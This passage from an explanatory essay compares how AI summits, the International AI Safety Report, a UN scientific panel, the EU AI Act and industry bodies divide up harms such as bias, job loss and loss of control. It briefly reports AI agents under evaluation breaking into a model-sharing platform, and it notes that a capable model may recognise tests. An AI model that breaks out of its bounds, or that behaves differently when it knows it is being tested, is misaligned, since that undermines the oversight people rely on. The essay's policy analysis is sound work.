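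The second summit met in Seoul in May 2024. In its declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, leaders called for cooperation on "safety, innovation and inclusivity" and named human rights and privacy among the things to protect. Ten countries and the EU signed it, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and 27 countries and the EU signed a statement by ministers the next day. The specific promises were already in a different document from the broad aims. In it, sixteen companies promised to set limits for severe risks and to hold back any model that they could not keep within those limits.

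France called the third meeting, in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Its closing statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and 58 countries signed it along with the EU and the African Union. Business Standard reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government thought the text was not clear enough about how to govern AI in practice and did not deal properly with national security.

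The declaration from the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, covers access to computing, economic growth, science, skills and energy use (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the words "risk", "bias" or "privacy". Governments in New Delhi found it "important" to deepen their understanding of "potential security aspects", where at Bletchley they had found it "especially urgent" to understand potential risks better.

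According to an early GDN Online report, 86 countries backed the New Delhi text, which contained no concrete commitments. The ministry's list later reached 90, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, gave the declaration and a $200 billion boost equal prominence in the headline. Outside the main text, leading AI companies voluntarily promised to share evidence on how AI affects jobs and skills, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

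| Summit | Catastrophic risk | Everyday harms | Growth and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Main subject of the joint programme | Named, then left to other forums | Background |
| Seoul, 2024 | One of three aims; separate company promises | Rights and privacy named | Two of the three aims |
| Paris, 2025 | Minor | Inequality and rights prominent | Prominent |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | Retraining and energy use only | Main subject |

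The hosts' priorities explain much of this. Britain wanted a meeting on safety, while France and India wanted investment and a larger role for countries that do not build the leading models. The number of signatories probably mattered too, since the text with the most signatories also contains the least to object to. But the host and the guest list both changed with each summit, so it is impossible to separate their effects.

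No summit text passes the third test for any harm. Bletchley came closest to passing the first two because several governments set up testing institutes around the same time, but it did so only for frontier risks.

### Where the Safety Report puts each harm

The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a scientific report on the most capable general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Asilomar principles, chaired the report. It presents the work of 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

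The experts sorted 13 risks by how the harm comes about. *Malicious use* covers people who mean to do harm, such as fraudsters or makers of biological weapons. *Malfunctions* are harms that nobody intends. *Systemic risks* come from the wide use of AI across society rather than from a single model. The four harms that matter most for this comparison went to two of the three groups:

| Harm | Group in 2025 | Evidence in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
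|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Malfunctions | Well established | No section |
| Loss of privacy | Systemic risks | Well established, but not shown to be widespread | No section |
| Loss of work | Systemic risks | Gradually emerging | Systemic risks |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Gradually emerging; experts far apart | Malfunctions |

This arrangement has an advantage over sorting harms into "near-term" and "long-term", because people can agree on how a harm arises without agreeing on when it will happen. It also places bias, which the 2015 research agenda left out, alongside loss of control, with about eight pages on bias and ten on loss of control.

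"Malfunction" is an awkward word for some kinds of bias, though. A hiring program that learns from an employer's past decisions may do what its developer trained it to do and still discriminate. Northpointe would have denied that COMPAS malfunctioned.

The experts graded evidence in words, without a formal scale. They called some harms "well established" and described evidence of others as gradually emerging. They also reported their disagreements. For example, some thought loss of control within the next several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but wanted action because the harm could be so severe. This approach avoids the false precision of a chart that multiplies likelihood by impact. But the experts didn't rank the 13 risks, which makes their work less helpful to a minister who has to divide a budget.

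In the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cut the 13 risks to eight. They kept loss of control and lost work, and added risks to human autonomy, such as excessive trust in a chatbot's answers. They dropped six: bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration in a few companies, and the gap between countries in AI research. They narrowed the list so that the report would focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier, where understanding is weakest, and leave wider concerns to other bodies, including a new UN panel.

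The later edition omits two of the harms that the first edition described as well established. That is defensible in a scientific review, which adds least on subjects that are already well understood. But the selection is a poor guide to which harms deserve action, and readers who treat the report as a general account of AI's dangers could easily mistake the selection for such a guide.

People from the earlier combined projects took part in the narrowing. Carina Prunkl, who had criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term", was one of the two lead writers in 2026, and Charlotte Stix, who had argued for agreements between the two communities, was in the writing group. The British institute, which no longer focused on bias, supplied part of the secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio attributed the change to extensive consultation.

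### The UN panel that took over the rest

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, is the body meant to cover the wider concerns. Bengio co-chairs it too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, including the economy, security, human rights and democracy, and child safety. In the same press release, Bengio warned that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The panel is therefore the closest successor to the combined agendas of 2016 to 2020 in the range of harms it covers.

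The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first special study was on loss of control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Seven months earlier, the second Safety Report had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss-of-control scenarios.

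The two judgements conflict less than they appear to, because they define loss of control differently. In the Safety Report, it means that nobody has a clear way to regain control. The UN panel uses the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An incident that people eventually halt can meet the panel's definition but not the report's. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it thought stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable agents.

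A panel on every kind of AI harm had good reason to study such an event first. That choice also shows how an urgent incident can take priority on a broad agenda when no part of the panel has time reserved for slower harms. One brief is too little to establish a pattern, and the panel may well study discrimination later.

Both expert groups partly pass the second test for the harms they cover. They have ways of weighing evidence, but no standard measurement that a company must repeat. They fail the third test by design, because scientists who want to be believed by governments that disagree with one another can hardly also enforce rules.

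### Two procedures in one European law

The AI Act works differently, with separate rules for separate harms. One part depends on what people use a system for. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work. It classes others as "high-risk", including many programs that select job applicants, decide on credit or help the police assess offenders. Developers of high-risk systems must examine the data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Some organisations that use these systems, including public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

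COMPAS would probably count as high-risk if a European authority used it, regardless of how simple it is or how much computing went into it. The testing institutes and California's law on frontier models lack this breadth.

The other part covers general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model carries *systemic risk* if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In the Act, this term means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, which differs from its meaning in the Safety Report. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises this part, while national authorities supervise most high-risk uses. Companies that break either set of rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million,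 whichever is higher. The maximum for a banned use is 7 per cent or €35 million.

Discrimination and loss of control therefore each have an owner, a method and a consequence, even though neither community had to accept the other's reasons. This resembles the compromise that suited Ana and Ben, the two supporters of an audit rule.

The Act's main omission is a procedure for dealing with job losses, a harm that appeared in many of the earlier principles. It regulates software that hires or manages people, and employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. But no authority has to assess how many jobs a model might eliminate, and no company faces a fine for eliminating them. The omission is defensible because unemployment depends on the whole economy, and most governments deal with it through taxes, benefits and training.

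### The risks left optional

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that independent experts had written to help developers follow the rules on general-purpose models. Bengio had chaired one of the working groups. Companies that sign the chapter on safety and security must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
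- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers.

For each one, they must test the model, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and withhold the model or add safeguards if the risk is too high.

The dispute was about the other risks. Earlier drafts had required companies to consider large-scale discrimination, but in the third draft, in March 2025, the experts moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the drafting process because it thought the code neglected the right to reliable information. The final version is a little stricter. It requires signatories to look for other systemic risks and gives risks to non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes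 as examples, but each company is the first to judge whether its model poses such a risk.

The Act's definition of systemic risk supports both sides. The risk must be specific to the most capable models, and discrimination is not, since a simple scoring program can also discriminate. But the definition also lists harm to fundamental rights among the effects to consider. People who wanted a short list could add that the high-risk rules already deal with discrimination, so a second assessment would cost money and reveal little.

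That last argument leaves out harms that are too small to notice in any one place. Suppose a thousand employers use hiring programs built on the same model, and the model rejects 82 per cent of women but 80 per cent of equally qualified men. An employer with 500 applicants of each sex would turn away about ten extra women, a gap that chance could easily produce. Across all the employers, that would be about 10,000 women. Each vendor could examine its own product honestly and find nothing, but a large enough test of the underlying model would reveal the difference.

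The critics were right about the gap between the two parts of the law, though the best remedy may be to require a bias test for widely used models rather than to treat bias the same way as biological weapons. A difference of two percentage points on such a test calls for correcting the model and testing it again, and only rarely for keeping it off the market.

The timetable also puts severe risks first. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply from the same month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those on hiring, credit and policing by up to 16 months. Under that proposal, a company could be fined for neglecting loss-of-control risks well before a vendor could be fined under the Act for a biased hiring program. Ordinary discrimination law applies in the meantime, but applicants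 who never learn how a program scored them struggle to use it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### The Partnership on AI and a new association

In October 2023, a few months after four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI published draft guidance for organisations that release large general-purpose models. A developer picks the kind of model, from specialised to frontier, and the kind of release, from closed to fully open, and gets a list of recommended practices. The list is longer for more capable models and more open releases. For frontier models, the Partnership advised developers to begin with restricted access.

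The recommendations cover both sets of harms. Developers should look for new dangers, invite outside testers and monitor the model after release. They should also respect human rights, treat the people who label data fairly, and measure environmental impact and any severe risks to the labour market. The recommendations improve considerably on the Partnership's founding tenets, because a developer can see which steps apply to its own model. They are also broader than the European code's compulsory list, and this is one of the few documents here that include job loss in a developer's procedure.

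A company that ignores it can remain a member, however, and the Partnership has no power to inspect a model. In practice, each developer is responsible for every harm on the list and reports on itself. Access Now complained about much the same weakness when it resigned in 2020.

Since then the Partnership has continued its work on labour and the media and begun to study AI agents. In September 2025 it recommended ways to detect agents' failures while they are running, with closer monitoring where the stakes are higher and the actions harder to reverse. This could help both a customer whose money an agent wrongly spends and a laboratory that fears losing control of one. The grants the Partnership won in 2025 and 2026 suggest that funders concerned with society still value it. But its income in 2024 was about a ninth of the British testing institute's present budget, and government institutes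 now have access to unreleased models, which the Partnership never got. The Partnership is useful mainly as a place where companies and civil society groups can work out shared advice.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI refers to both communities in its name. Its president is Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2015 research agenda. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the AI Action Summit, and a second a year later. Researchers on fairness and on loss of control can present work at the same event, which may help a little in a field where most collaborations stay inside one community. By the three tests it does no better than the Asilomar conference did, since it has no authority over developers and assesses no products. A learned society can be worthwhile without such authority, but its programme can include both safety and ethics for years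 without anyone deciding which should take priority.

### The Paris Call

In November 2026 President Macron brought leaders and AI executives together again, and this time the declaration covered only frontier models. It lists cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, and increasingly autonomous or misaligned models, including loss of control, as dangers, but does not mention bias, privacy or jobs. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

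Britain had refused to sign the broad Paris statement of 2025 but, according to the Dutch list, it signed this narrower one. It had also signed the New Delhi declaration, which was broad and mentioned no risks, so breadth alone does not explain its choices.

The promises are more specific than anything from the earlier summits. Developers agreed to build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to disclose known risks, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. But outside testing applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the common evaluation framework does not yet exist. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text lacked effective enforcement, and Stanciuc pointed out that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The signatories left penalties to national authorities.

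The Paris Call names the parties responsible for severe risks and promises a method, but adds no consequences of its own. It belongs with the narrow frontier-safety bodies, even though it grew out of a summit series that began with a combined agenda.

### Does separating the procedures work better?

The table applies the three tests to each institution.

| Institution | Harms covered | Owner | Method of assessment | Consequence |
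|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Both, without discrimination | None | None | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | Both, without job loss | Governments for frontier risks; unnamed forums for the rest | Promised for frontier risks | None |
| Safety Report, 2025 | Both | Expert writers, for evidence only | Review of research | None |
| Safety Report, 2026 | Frontier risks and work | Expert writers, for evidence only | Review of research | None |
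| UN panel | Both | Expert members, for evidence only | Review of research | None |
| AI Act and code | Both, without job loss | AI Office and national authorities | Compulsory, except for bias in general-purpose models | Fines |
| Partnership on AI guidance | Both | Each developer | Recommended practices by model and release | None |
| Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Both | None | None | None |
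| Paris Call | Frontier risks only | Developers and governments | Common framework, still to come | None of its own |

The European law does best, and it is also the clearest case of separate procedures within one framework. But unlike the others, it is a law, which may also explain why it does better. No example here shows whether a single list backed by fines would also have worked better than separate voluntary procedures.

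Listing harms separately did little by itself to keep them from being dropped. The Safety Report had a section for each harm in 2025, and its writers could remove six of them a year later without disturbing the rest. IEEE had similarly published its guide without the chapter on superintelligence. The Bletchley governments also separated bias from frontier risks, but named nobody in particular to deal with bias. But the Commission cannot remove the AI Act's coverage of discrimination alone. It had to propose an amendment even to change the Act's dates, and Parliament and the member states have to vote on it.

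There is a modest case, then, for giving each harm its own test, supervisor and legal basis, and for sharing only the rules on records, access and incident reports. The evidence is weaker than the reasoning, because the table compares powers on paper and does not show whether fewer people suffer discrimination or whether dangerous models stay in the laboratory. The fining powers over general-purpose models are only months old. A better test would compare the error rates of hiring programs before and after the high-risk rules apply, ideally alongside similar programs in a country without such rules. Even that kind of comparison would not be possible for loss of control, so supervisors will have to rely on incidents, near misses and the results of tests, which a capable model may recognise as tests.
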